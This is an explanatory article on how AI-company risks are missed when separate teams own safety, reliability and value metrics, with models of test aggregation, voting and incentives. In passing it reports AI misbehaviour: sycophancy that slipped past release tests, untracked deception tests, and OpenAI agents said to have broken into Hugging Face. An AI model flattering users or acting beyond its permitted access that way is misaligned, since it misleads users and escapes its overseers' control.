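# How risks are missed when separate teams own an AI company's safety, reliability and value metrics

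## What the three kinds of metrics measure and how a risk falls between them

At a company that runs an AI chatbot, some staff count how often the chatbot gives harmful answers, some track whether the service is up and how quickly it responds, and some look at whether customers like it and come back. They usually work in different teams, with different managers and targets. This separation makes sense because the work calls for different skills, but it also means that a danger can go unnoticed or unaddressed while every team's figures look fine.

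The problem has no settled name. Recent writers on AI governance call parts of it the silo problem, the cross-team problem or the fragmentation of ownership. The broader term "aggregation failure" covers harmful outcomes that separate teams could have detected or stopped if they had combined their measurements differently.

### Safety, reliability and value

A safety metric measures harm or dangerous behavior. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a voluntary framework from the US standards agency NIST, defines a safe system as one that does not, under defined conditions, endanger human life, health, property or the environment. A chatbot company needs something it can count, such as the safe completion rate in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models. This is the share of difficult conversations in which the model's responses and actions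 break none of OpenAI's safety policies. Another metric comes from a test against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions. An attacker gets a fixed number of attempts, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help every time.

A reliability metric measures whether a system works consistently as specified. NIST adopts a definition of reliability as an item's ability to "perform as required, without failure" for a given time under given conditions. For a chatbot, the two standard examples are availability (how much of the time the service works) and latency (how long a user waits for a response). A target of 99.9% availability allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month.

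Value metrics measure worth to users or to the business, not moral values. OpenAI tracks whether people return to ChatGPT daily, weekly or monthly, according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). In OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), Sarah Friar proposes cost per successful task as a measure for business customers. A company calculates it by dividing everything it spends on a kind of work, including human review and repeated attempts, by the number of tasks that met the required standard.

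Job notices from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, give a fair picture of which teams handle reliability and safety. Anthropic has advertised for a manager to lead engineers who define and achieve its reliability metrics, with targets for availability and latency. Its Safeguards team, which it describes separately from the research and product teams, builds protections against misuse. Srivastava and Sah (2026) observe in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that value metrics fall most naturally to finance, product and business staff, who are closest to the outcome. In one reliability notice, Anthropic tells applicants that reliability "transcends any single team's boundaries", so one group has to look at the whole picture, meaning the path a request takes through the company's software and hardware. That group could do its job perfectly and still not know whether the answer hurt anyone.

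The three kinds of metrics also overlap more than the division of teams suggests. OpenAI's safety document reports how often the model refuses legitimate requests, which a product manager would call a value problem. Friar counts dependability as part of value. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), another part of the same framework, says safety metrics should reflect reliability and the time a company takes to respond to failures. A wrong answer about a medicine could therefore be classed as a safety, reliability or value problem, and the choice may depend on who receives the complaint.

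### What it means to own a metric

A metric owner is the team that defines a metric, watches it and answers for the result. It helps to distinguish these three jobs from each other and from the power to stop a release, because a company can merge one of the four across teams and leave the others unchanged.

Defining a metric means deciding what counts. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety tests, documents metrics that share a familiar name but have incompatible definitions, different kinds of judge and different rules for adding up scores. Two teams can therefore agree that "safety" is at 98% while measuring different things. A metric's definition can also come from an unexpected team. In its job notice *Data Scientist, Safeguards*, Anthropic asks the safety team's analysts to work with product, engineering and policy staff on defining "key company success metrics".

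Pandey (2026) notes in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* that the staff who track a model's accuracy and the staff who track user retention use different dashboards, sample at different frequencies and may have no shared process for raising an alarm.

Rewards can also lead a team to miss a risk. If a company promotes engineers for a low error rate, they have a reason to make the system return a result, even an outdated one, instead of an error message. They may never think of this as a trade-off with safety, because nobody has made them responsible for safety.

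Finally, a test can be launch-blocking, meaning that failing it stops a release unless a named person overrides the result. Many tests that companies run and report are not launch-blocking. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained that its blocking safety tests dealt mostly with direct harms by malicious users, while it used tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress. By September 2026, OpenAI had added blocking alignment tests before internal use of its Astra models, among the controls it tightened after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The people in charge of AI governance can also lack the power to stop a release. *Governing at Machine Speed* (2026) cites a survey by the auditing firm Schellman in which 42% of organizations gave authority over AI governance to a single role, typically the chief information officer, and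 adds that this person often cannot halt a deployment. The survey figure is second-hand and "often" has no number attached, so this is better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is.

### The evaluability gap

Srivastava and Sah give the most direct description of separate teams watching one system. Model-risk staff build monitoring dashboards, operations staff track performance in deployment, and business staff measure adoption and value. The three groups use overlapping data and inform the same decisions, but they work largely independently. As a result, in their view, the company pays several times for similar monitoring and, more seriously, nobody has all the evidence needed to judge, for example, whether the system is both fit to run and worth running.

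Their name for the resulting condition is the evaluability gap, and they define it with a simple rule. Let D be a decision, such as releasing a model, and let E be the evidence available. Conf(D | E) is the confidence, from 0 to 1, that the evidence justifies the decision. The company should act only if

Conf(D | E) > τ(D),

where τ(D) is a threshold that rises with the stakes. The gap exists when confidence falls short of the threshold. What matters for separate teams is the E. On this account new evidence can lower confidence as well as raise it. Three teams could each clear the threshold on their own evidence, and the company could still fall below it once someone put the evidence together.

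Srivastava and Sah leave open how to put it together, which they regard as the most important theoretical question remaining in their program. They also say that nobody has checked the framework against the results of real decisions, and they give no cases or counts to support their account of the three teams. The account describes a mechanism well, but it is not evidence that the mechanism is common.

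They also propose that departments share ownership of measurement instead of one department taking it over. Engineering and product teams would produce evidence, audit and finance would check it, and a board or committee would set thresholds and settle conflicts.

### An invented chatbot with three green dashboards

Imagine that an AI company runs a customer-service chatbot for an online pharmacy. In one month, three of its teams each make an improvement.

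- The reliability team deals with a slow prescription database. When the database lags, the chatbot now reads a saved copy, up to a day old, and no longer returns an error. The error rate falls.
- The safety team finds that the chatbot refuses too many harmless questions, so it lets the chatbot state the dose on a customer's own prescription. In tests, the chatbot quotes the record correctly every time.
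- The product team removes a line that told customers to confirm doses with a pharmacist. It runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new version and the company compares their behavior with that of everyone else. Ratings go up.

Suppose a doctor halves a patient's dose in the morning. That evening, the patient asks the chatbot how much to take. The database is slow, so the chatbot reads yesterday's copy and states the old dose without suggesting that the patient check it.

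In a combined effect like this one, each part or change passes its own test but the whole is harmful. Without the saved copy, the patient would have seen an error message. Without the safety team's change, the chatbot would have declined to answer. If the old line had still been in place, the patient might have called a pharmacist.

A hypothetical example helps explain why the dashboards stay green. Suppose customers ask 50,000 dose questions a month, the chatbot uses the saved copy for one in 100 of them, and one in 50 of those customers has had a change of dose since the company saved the copy. The chatbot would then give ten wrong doses a month. If the safety team checks a random 2,000 of the dose conversations, its sample will contain an average of 0.4 wrong answers. Even if a wrong answer is in the sample, the graders would probably pass it, because they compare the chatbot's answer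 with the record the chatbot read. But the reliability team logs every use of the saved copy, and the product team, which notifies customers of changes to their prescriptions, logs every change. Anyone who matched the two logs against the month's dose questions could identify all ten customers.

Suppose next that a pharmacist notices one of the errors and reports it. A support clerk files the report under "outdated data", a category that belongs to the reliability team. An engineer finds that the copy was nineteen hours old, within the specified one-day limit, and closes the ticket. This is a misclassified warning, meaning that it was filed under one team's category and never reached the people who would have seen its importance. A safety reviewer would have asked how many other patients had received an old dose.

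Or suppose the report does reach a safety reviewer. The reviewer recommends in writing to the next release meeting that a human handle dose questions whenever the database is slow. The launch-blocking tests all pass, since they only cover requests for forbidden content. The company's decision rights, its written statement of who may pause, stop, approve or restart an activity, let the reviewer advise but leave the decision to the head of product, who approves the release. The reviewer has given a warning without authority, meaning the warning was considered in the decision but the reviewer had no formal power to change the outcome.

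The pharmacy is fictional, but engineers report a fault similar to its central one. Pandey describes a system whose profile service began to time out. The system fell back on saved or default values, later steps treated these as complete, and it wrongly approved some requests while its logs recorded no failures. Engineers could find the problem only by comparing delays in the service with shifts in the decisions. In Pandey's simulation of such a decline over 200 calls to a tool, the share of incomplete responses rose from 4% to 58%, while accuracy, the figure that a separate team would monitor, fell only from 0.87 to 0.84. The simulation uses artificial data built to resemble what Pandey saw in practice, and the real cases omit company names and internal figures. This evidence makes the mechanism credible but doesn't show how often it occurs. *AGL-1* (2026) describes a similar hazard, in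 which a customer-support agent may retrieve an outdated policy or use a stored note that a different team wrote.

### Two rival explanations

When a company's figures looked good and harm followed anyway, the division between teams is one possible explanation, but two others are always worth considering.

Harm can also occur because nobody measured the risk, or because leaders knew of it and accepted it. If the reliability team had kept no log of when the chatbot used the saved copy, nobody could have matched those times with the prescription changes, and putting every dashboard on one screen would still have shown no problem. Alternatively, the head of product might have read an estimate of ten wrong doses a month, judged that the chatbot still made fewer mistakes than a busy telephone line, and released it. That decision might be bad or even defensible, but the head of product would have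 had the information when making it.

A case is an aggregation failure, rather than one of these, if joint ownership would have changed the decision. Joint ownership here means that one group holds all three teams' evidence, answers for all three results and can stop the release.

Asking whether a joint team would have caught the risk invites hindsight, because one can always imagine a team clever enough to have thought of the missing test. The claim that the risk was missed because the teams were separate then becomes impossible to refute. To apply the question fairly, an investigator needs evidence of the risk from before the harm, such as a log, a complaint, a memo or a tester's concern. Without such evidence, "nobody measured it" is the better explanation, even if the division of teams helps to explain why nobody did.

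Acceptance poses a different difficulty because whether someone accepts a risk may depend on what they are accountable for. A head of product whose promotion depends only on ratings may accept ten wrong doses, while one who is also accountable for injuries may not. In that case, a shared reward might have changed the decision, but a shared dashboard would not have. So the answer can depend on which of the four meanings of ownership is used.

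In many cases, good records would show whether a company overlooked a risk or knowingly accepted it. NIST asks organizations to document the risks they will not or cannot measure, and asks executives to take responsibility for decisions about risk. Without such records, the same event can be consistent with either explanation. For example, OpenAI said it had no release test for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, when it updated GPT-4o in 2025, but it also said it launched the update despite some testers' unease.

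### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use a formal model to prove that sensible teams, each following its own rule, will make a bad joint decision under stated assumptions, but not to estimate how often real companies meet those assumptions. Experiments on groups give better evidence of cause and effect because the experimenter controls who receives which information and can compare the results. However, volunteers in a short exercise don't have careers at stake or company deadlines to meet.

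Much of the detail about what happens inside AI companies comes from their own incident reports. Only insiders can describe which tests ran and who raised doubts, but they also choose what to publish. Admitting that they had no test for a problem is more comfortable than admitting that they knew about it. Outside investigators who can legally demand documents and testimony are much better placed to establish who knew what and when. But they tend to arrive after serious harm, so their cases leave out the warnings that someone caught in time.

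Records of safety-team reorganizations show where authority moved and who left, but a departure is weak evidence that any particular risk went unaddressed. Interviews and surveys can cover ordinary practice, including at companies that have had no public incident, but people report what they believe about their employer, which may be wrong. *Governing at Machine Speed* cites one survey in which organizations reported 82% confidence in how they governed their AI agents but actively monitored 47.1% of the agents they had deployed.

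## The mathematics of combining several teams' tests into one decision

When several teams' tests feed into one decision, harms can add up across teams, evidence can stay split between teams, the number of tests can distort the result, and votes can contradict each other. A small model of each problem shows which assumptions it depends on. The figures in the models are hypothetical unless a source is named.

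### Two changes that pass separately and fail together

Suppose an AI company tolerates a total harm of at most 0.5 on some scale, and two teams are each about to change its chatbot. If the changes have sizes x and y, then

harm = x + y + 10xy.

The term 10xy is the interaction, the harm that appears only when users get both changes. If each change has a size of 0.3, each team measures a harm of 0.3 when it tests its own change alone, and both changes pass. Once both are live, the harm is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.5, three times the limit.

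The interaction accounts for most of that, but the sum alone is 0.6, which already exceeds the limit because each team treated the whole limit as its own. The company could fix this part without joint testing by giving each team half the limit, 0.25. But with the interaction, two changes of 0.25 still produce a harm of 1.125. Two equal changes are safe together only if each is below about 0.145, and calculating that threshold requires knowing the interaction coefficient, 10. Finding the coefficient requires testing both changes at once, or someone who understands both well enough to predict how they will combine.

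If the second team tests after the first has released its change, it measures a rise of 1.2 and its own change fails. Testing in sequence therefore catches a strong interaction, but it misses harms that simply add up if each team measures only the rise from its own change. Even with no interaction, a dozen changes that each add 0.3 could pass one after another and leave the product with a harm of 3.6.

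If the teams run A/B tests at the same time, each team's result depends on how many users have the other team's change. If half of them do, the first team measures the average of 0.3 and 1.2, which is 0.75, and fails. If only one user in ten has the other change, the first team measures 0.39 and passes.

*Multi-Experiment Analysis* (Hosseini, 2026) gives a real case of this averaging from LinkedIn. One experiment redesigned a page that led visitors toward a subscription, while another changed the wording of part of the same page. Analyzed by itself, the best redesign seemed to raise the conversion rate by 26.2%, but that figure averaged over the different wordings visitors saw. With the original wording, the redesign raised conversions by 48.6%. The best new wording raised them by 62.3% on the old page, and the two changes together raised them by 96%, less than the sum of their separate effects.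 The 26.2% figure therefore described a mix of wordings that would not exist after launch. The stakes here were only commercial, but a safety metric could mislead in the same way.

The standard way to measure an interaction is a factorial design, which tests every combination: neither change, each one alone, and both. Spotify's *metric interaction effects* defines the interaction as the combined effect minus the sum of the individual effects, which in the model is 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. With many changes, there are too many combinations to test. A hundred simultaneous changes form 4,950 pairs and about 10^30 possible sets, and Spotify has more than 300 teams running over 10,000 experiments a year. Hosseini recommends looking at only two or three overlapping experiments at a time. The LinkedIn method reconstructs the combinations afterward from experiments that happened to overlap. It assumes that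 one experiment doesn't change who enters another, but in one case 96% of users without a new notification never entered a second experiment, compared with 79% of those who got it.

Microsoft's *A/B Interactions* describes an obvious example of two tests interacting, in which one turns an advertisement's text red and the other turns its background red. But when Microsoft checked every pair of tests running on a single day in four major products, it found no detectable interactions in three of the products. In the fourth, it found them in about one in 50,000 combinations of a test pair and a metric. No change in those cases had a significant benefit alongside one version of the other test and a significant harm alongside the other version.

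This is good evidence that companies needn't test every pair of changes for effects on ordinary product metrics, but much weaker evidence about rare harms. Microsoft acknowledges that its check could have missed small differences, and a fault like the pharmacy chatbot's, with ten wrong doses in 50,000 questions, would barely move an average. The check also didn't address effects that simply add up across changes without interacting.

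LinkedIn's experience suggests that joint analysis is useful when somebody already suspects a problem. In an audit of about 50 such analyses, roughly a third involved experiments from different teams, and 80–85% changed or informed a decision. In one case, two experiments both seemed to be hurting the company's metrics, and the analysis traced most of the damage to a platform migration. Without the analysis, the company might have shut down both experiments and left the cause in place.

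### Evidence that no team puts together

Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of having a serious fault. Safety, reliability and product staff have each noticed a different warning sign. Each sign appears 80% of the time if the fault exists and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so it is four times as likely with the fault as without it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in terms of odds:

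odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A 2% chance is odds of 1 to 49. One warning sign multiplies them by four, giving 4 to 49, or about 7.5%. If the signs are independent, each further sign multiplies the odds by four again, so two signs give 16 to 49, or about 25%, and all three give 64 to 49, or about 57%. A company that delays any launch with more than a 30% chance of a serious fault would go ahead on the evidence of any one or two teams, but would delay the launch if it combined the evidence of all three.

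Srivastava and Sah left open how a company should combine its teams' evidence. A company can use Bayes' rule if it knows the likelihood ratios and the evidence is independent, though in practice it would have to estimate both the ratios and the degree of independence. Averaging the teams' risk scores ignores the fact that three separate sources point the same way, so here it gives 7.5% again.

The company also needs to hear from teams that looked and found nothing. If the product team checked for its sign of the fault and didn't see it, that result is four times more likely without the fault (80%) than with it (20%). The three results together multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4, so the probability of a fault falls to 7.5%. If the company had counted only the two alarms, it would have estimated 25%.

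Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. The three teams may be reading the same log, or using the same AI model to grade conversations. Suppose that all three teams are in effect looking at one shared sign with probability c, and that their signs are otherwise independent. Then c is also the correlation between any two teams' results, both when the fault exists and when it doesn't. When all three teams report a warning, the chance of a fault is as follows.

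| Correlation between teams | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| 0 | 57% |
| 0.1 | 29% |
| 0.2 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 1 | 7.5% |

A correlation of just 0.1 cuts the figure by about half, which puts it below the company's 30% threshold. This happens because three independent false alarms would be very rare (0.2³, or 0.8%), so even an occasional shared mistake becomes the most likely cause of three false alarms.

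Statisticians have studied this loss for decades. Clemen and Winkler (1985) found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that each additional source can quickly lose value. A common formula for the equivalent number, when n sources have an average correlation ρ between their errors, is

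effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

This never exceeds 1/ρ, however many sources a company adds. The formula measures the precision of an estimate made by averaging the sources, so it doesn't reproduce the table exactly.

AI judges, the models that companies use to grade other models' answers, make surprisingly correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on the same 400 pairs of answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were worth about 1.4 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine somewhat older models from seven families and found them worth about 2.2 independent judges. Asking one model repeatedly is even less informative. In a test reported in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025),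 ten ratings from the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

Shared errors also make unanimous agreement less reassuring. Kohli found that all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that independence would imply. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of a panel of independent judges.

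These studies measured judges on language and preference tasks, not teams looking for faults. Still, three teams whose dashboards all depend on similar AI judges may have little more evidence than one team would. Adding a different kind of source would help more than adding another similar judge. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker, openly available models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. For the pharmacy chatbot, customer complaints and database logs would probably be more independent of each other than two AI graders reading the same conversations.

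### Ten guardrails and one release

A company that brings all its teams' tests to one release meeting has to decide how many failures should stop the release. Many of these tests concern guardrail metrics, which a change need not improve but must not worsen beyond a set margin. Suppose ten teams each bring one test, the results are independent, and the change is harmless.

A company can release a change unless a test finds significant evidence that something got worse. With ten independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance that a harmless change triggers at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Alternatively, the company can release the change only if every test shows that any loss is smaller than a set margin. These are called non-inferiority tests, and the power of each is the chance that a harmless change passes it. With 80% power in each test, the chance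 of passing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%, so this rule blocks about 89% of harmless changes.

Teams can reduce false alarms by making each test stricter, but the tests will then miss more real harms. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the overall rate stays below 5%. With the same number of users, though, a test that used to detect a given harm 80% of the time will detect it only about 46% of the time. No team can sensibly choose its threshold alone, because the right one depends on how many tests the other teams are running. A metric owner whose managers penalize only missed problems also has a reason to keep the more sensitive setting.

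If the ten metrics always moved together, the chance of a false alarm would be 5% and a harmless change would pass 80% of the time. Real metrics fall somewhere in between.

*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the rule Spotify uses to combine its tests. The rule sorts metrics by their role in the decision, and Spotify releases a change only if it meets four conditions.

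| Kind of metric | Example | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Minutes of music played | At least one improves significantly |
| Guardrail | Minutes of podcasts played | Every one passes its non-inferiority test |
| Deterioration | Share of users with a crash | None gets significantly worse |
| Quality | Whether the test groups have the expected sizes | No test finds a problem with the experiment |

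Success and guardrail metrics must also meet the deterioration condition, so Spotify watches everything for signs of decline.

The rule is designed to limit false positives (releasing a change that doesn't deserve release) and false negatives (withholding one that does) in the final decision. The company will accept a false positive rate of at most α and a false negative rate of at most β. The corrections depend on how many chances there are to make each error.

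- With S success metrics, any one of them can justify a release, so each additional metric is another chance for a fluke. Each test therefore uses a false-positive rate of α/S.
- Guardrails need no such correction. If a change really does breach one guardrail, its chance of passing that test is at most α, and having to pass the others as well can only reduce it.
- A good change, however, has to get past all G guardrails and also show an improvement. Each of those tests therefore gets a false-negative rate of β/(G + 1).

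With ten guardrails and a target of 80% power for the whole decision, each test needs a false-negative rate of 0.2/11, or about 98.2% power. That takes roughly 2.3 times as many users as a test with 80% power.

The deterioration and quality tests can also stop a good change by mistake. The rule divides a total false-alarm allowance, α₋, equally among them and tightens the other tests to make up for it. The false-negative rate for each success and guardrail test becomes

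(β − α₋) / ((1 − α₋)(G + 1)).

With α₋ at 5% and ten guardrails, the power of each test has to rise a little further, to about 98.6%.

Schultzberg and colleagues checked the rule on simulated data with five success metrics, five guardrails, and two metrics of each other kind. When a change was truly good and its metrics were independent, the company would have released it only 26% of the time without corrections. Correcting only for false positives, the focus of the usual advice about multiple tests, raised that to 32%, while the full method raised it to 86%.

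The rule's main limitation for catching risks is that it covers only the metrics the company includes in the experiment. Schultzberg and colleagues report that staff hesitate to include some metrics as guardrails because a reliable test would need too many users. This is especially likely for metrics that track rare but serious harms. If managers then consider the excluded metrics informally, nobody knows the error rate of the actual decision.

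The margins can also let a metric decline slowly. A guardrail that allows a loss of 1% will usually pass a change that causes a loss of 0.5%, and twenty such changes could lower the metric by about 10%. The deterioration tests offer some protection, but only if they have enough users to detect a loss that small.

The 80% target reflects a music service's priorities. For a severe enough harm, it might be right to block many harmless changes to stop one dangerous one. But the company should choose that trade-off deliberately, not end up with it because ten teams each picked a conventional setting.

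### Three leads vote on a launch

Even perfect tests don't settle whether to launch if the people reading them disagree. Suppose the heads of safety, reliability and product agree that the company should block a launch if and only if a suspected fault is real and can reach users. They vote as follows.

| | The fault is real | It can reach users | Block the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
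| Reliability lead | Yes | No | No |
| Product lead | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The group's majority positions are inconsistent, even though each lead's own views are consistent. Two of the three leads believe the fault is real, and two believe it can reach users, yet two vote to launch. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges.

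*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives an example about workplace safety. Three workers who own a company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to buy it if and only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different one of these conditions, so all three vote against the guard, even though a majority accepts each condition.

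Changing from a simple majority to some other voting rule doesn't remove the problem in general. List and Pettit proved this for any group of two or more people judging at least two separate claims, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. They wanted the group's judgments to be as rational as those of its members, which means

- complete: the group accepts each claim or its negation,
- consistent: it never accepts both, and
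- deductively closed: it accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

Their theorem is that no voting procedure can guarantee all of this while also meeting three further conditions:

- Universal domain: the procedure works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference who holds which judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a claim depends only on the members' judgments on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

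The leads' votes are enough to prove the theorem for a group of three. Let P be "the fault is real" and Q be "it can reach users", so that voting against a block means accepting "not both". P, Q and "not both" each have two supporters. Anonymity and systematicity require the group to treat claims with equal support alike, so it must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, a claim it has not accepted. The full proof extends this to groups of any size.

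A group can escape by giving up one of the conditions, and List and Pettit discuss six ways to do so. Two of them, accepting contradictions and ignoring what follows from one's own conclusions, are of little use to anyone who has to act. Companies could do something like the other four.

The leads could talk until their views are closer, which gives up universal domain. Their views are close enough if the leads can be arranged in one line so that, on every claim, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are all on the other. With an odd number of leads, the majority view then matches that of the person in the middle and is therefore consistent.

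The company could give one person the final say, which gives up anonymity. This is probably the most familiar arrangement, but it matters how the leads report their judgments. An executive who hears only "two to one for launching" won't learn that one majority believes the fault is real and another believes it can reach users. If the executive hears all of this and launches anyway, the company has accepted the risk knowingly.

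Another way is to vote only on the reasons and let the decision follow from them, which gives up systematicity. In the example, this blocks the launch. But people may disagree about which claims count as the reasons. A product lead who is sure that the launch should go ahead might treat that as the starting point and conclude that the fault can't be serious.

Finally, the group could give up completeness by requiring more than a simple majority and leaving some questions undecided. With k claims, requiring a majority larger than (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. With three claims, that means more than two-thirds, so three leads would have to be unanimous. They would then decide nothing, and the outcome would depend on whether the company launches by default or only after a decision to launch.

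The theorem applies to yes-or-no judgments, which discard information about how confident people are. Suppose each "yes" in the table means a 90% chance and each "no" a 20% chance, and that each lead treats the two questions as independent. The safety lead then puts the chance of a real fault reaching users at 81%, and the other two put it at 18%. Averaging these figures gives 39%, while averaging the leads' answers to each question first and then multiplying gives 44%, so the order of the steps still matters. Averaging also has the same weakness it had with the warning signs. But a company that delays launches above a 30% risk would delay this launch under either method, even though two of its three leads voted to go ahead.

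## Models of incentives and divided organizations

A team with a sound test for a risk may still give that risk little attention if the team's pay depends on something else. Economists and management researchers have modeled this problem and the effects of splitting connected decisions among departments. Some of their models support giving safety its own team, while others show how separate teams can work against each other.

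### A bonus for one task out of two

The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer and a worker with several tasks. The worker chooses how much effort tᵢ to put into each one. The employer sees only a signal of the results, which in the simplest version is

xᵢ = tᵢ + noise,

and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of αᵢ for each unit of xᵢ. The noise has variance σᵢ², which is large when a task is hard to measure. If the noise in different signals is independent, the best contract maximizes the combined gain to employer and worker:

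B(t) − C(t) − ½r(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …).

Here B is the value of the work, C is the worker's private cost of effort, and the last term is the cost of making the worker's pay depend partly on luck. This last cost rises with r, the worker's aversion to risk.

The key assumption is that the cost of effort, C, depends only on the total hours worked, t₁ + t₂ + …, so an hour spent on one task raises the cost of an hour on any other. The worker therefore puts every hour into the task with the highest bonus rate, and will work on two tasks only if their rates are equal.

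Suppose an engineer ships improvements to a chatbot, which the company counts, and investigates strange complaints from users, which it can't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will willingly do some work for a fixed wage and let the employer decide how to divide it. Say this engineer will work 40 hours a week for a fixed wage, and the value of the week is the hours spent on one task multiplied by the hours spent on the other. With 20 hours on each, the week is worth 400. If the company then adds a bonus for shipping, the engineer might work 45 hours but spend them all on shipping, so the week is worth 45 × 0 = 0, while the company's figures would show shipping effort more than doubling. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential in this way, the best bonus is zero, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk.

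If the company can measure the investigations, but only badly, it has to pay the same rate for both tasks to get both done. As a share of p, the value of one more hour of work, the best rate is

α/p = 1 / (1 + k(σ₁² + σ₂²)),

where k combines the worker's aversion to risk with how quickly extra effort becomes costly. Let k be 1, the noise in the shipping metric 0.25 and the noise in the safety metric 4. An engineer who only ships should get a bonus of 80% of the value of the work. For one who does both jobs, the best rate is 19%, because the noise in the safety metric makes strong rewards for either task too risky.

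Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that employers behave this way. Among electronics companies, the best predictor of whether a company employed its own salespeople or used independent representatives was how hard it was to measure individual sales. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay. This evidence fits the model, but it doesn't show that launch bonuses draw effort away from safety at AI companies.

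The employer in the model also understands all of this. A real company that pays large launch bonuses may have overlooked the effect on safety work, or it may have decided that the lost work was acceptable. An observer couldn't tell which from the pay scheme alone.

### A separate job for work that is hard to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom then give the employer two identical workers and many small tasks to divide between them. They find that no task should be a joint responsibility, because that would expose both workers' pay to the noise in one measure without getting any more work done. They also find that one worker should take all the tasks that are hardest to measure and the other the easiest, with weaker bonuses and a lighter workload for the first.

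With the same numbers as before, an engineer who only ships can have a bonus rate of 80% and one who only investigates can have a rate of 20%. The investigator isn't tempted to neglect complaints for better-paid shipping work, because shipping is no longer part of the job.

An employer can also protect hard-to-measure work by forbidding activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to employees doing personal business at work, but the same reasoning would support a rule against product managers borrowing safety staff before a launch.

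The job-design result is a strong theoretical argument for a separate safety team. It also counts against the shared ownership that Srivastava and Sah proposed, if sharing means that everyone's bonus depends on every metric. But it assumes that the employer can divide tasks freely, and Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that a company often can't separate output from quality. For example, an engineer who rewrites a chatbot's instructions to please users may change its safety in the same edit.

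The employer in the model also knows how the tasks combine to produce value, so there are no hidden risks. The model therefore gives a reason to avoid shared bonuses but none to withhold information.

### Eight goals and no acceptable change

Ethiraj and Levinthal (2009), in *Hoping for A to Z While Rewarding Only A*, object that Holmstrom and Milgrom's job design matches each action to a single goal, when one action often affects several. They simulate a firm with 24 yes-or-no decisions, four departments and between one and eight goals. Every decision gets a random score from 0 to 1 on each goal, and the firm's performance on a goal is the average of those scores. In each period, a department tries reversing one decision and keeps the change only if it helps at least one goal and hurts none. They ran each version 250 times, for 250 periods each time.

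With one goal and no interactions between decisions, average performance rose from about 0.5 to 0.66. With two goals it reached only 0.58, and with eight the firm made no progress at all. A short calculation explains these figures. A random change has a one-in-two chance of helping any given goal, so its chance of helping all G goals is 1/2^G. A change that passes raises the decision's score by an average of one-third. Expected final performance is therefore

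½ + 1/(3 × 2^G),

or 0.667 for one goal, 0.583 for two and 0.501 for eight. With eight goals, only one change in 256 is acceptable, and about 91% of firms would find none among their 24 decisions.

This resembles a release meeting where every team has a veto and nobody accepts even a tiny loss. Guardrail margins like Spotify's are one way out. Ethiraj and Levinthal tested three others in firms whose decisions did interact:

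- the whole firm pursues one goal and ignores the rest,
- the whole firm pursues one goal at a time and changes it periodically, or
- each department pursues its own one or two goals.

All three did better than pursuing every goal at once. They were about equally good with four goals. With eight, separate departmental goals worked best because every goal still had someone working on it. The advantage shrank when more of the interactions were between departments, since departments kept disrupting each other's improvements.

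So this simulation also supports separate owners, but it has two weaknesses as a guide to safety. Ethiraj and Levinthal judge the firm by its average across all goals, so a large gain in user ratings could offset a rise in injuries. The freeze also depends on managers being unable to weigh one goal against another. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite a good deal of psychological research for that assumption but accept that the problem would be trivial if managers could reduce all the goals to a single number.

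### Departments that undo each other's work

*Balancing Search and Stability* (2003), by Jan Rivkin and Nicolaj Siggelkow, looked more closely at interactions between departments. As Ethiraj and Levinthal describe it, the simulation varied the hierarchy, the departmental structure, and whether managers' incentives depended on their own department or the whole firm. It explored the tension between searching widely for good combinations of decisions and keeping them once found.

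*Organizing to Strategize in the Face of Interactions* (Rivkin and Siggelkow, 2006) develops the same idea. Each simulated firm faces a set of yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one choice can depend on the others. Different managers control different decisions and look for improvements. If the choices don't interact, each manager can improve their own part and the firm will reach the best combination without coordination. If the choices do interact, two things can go wrong.

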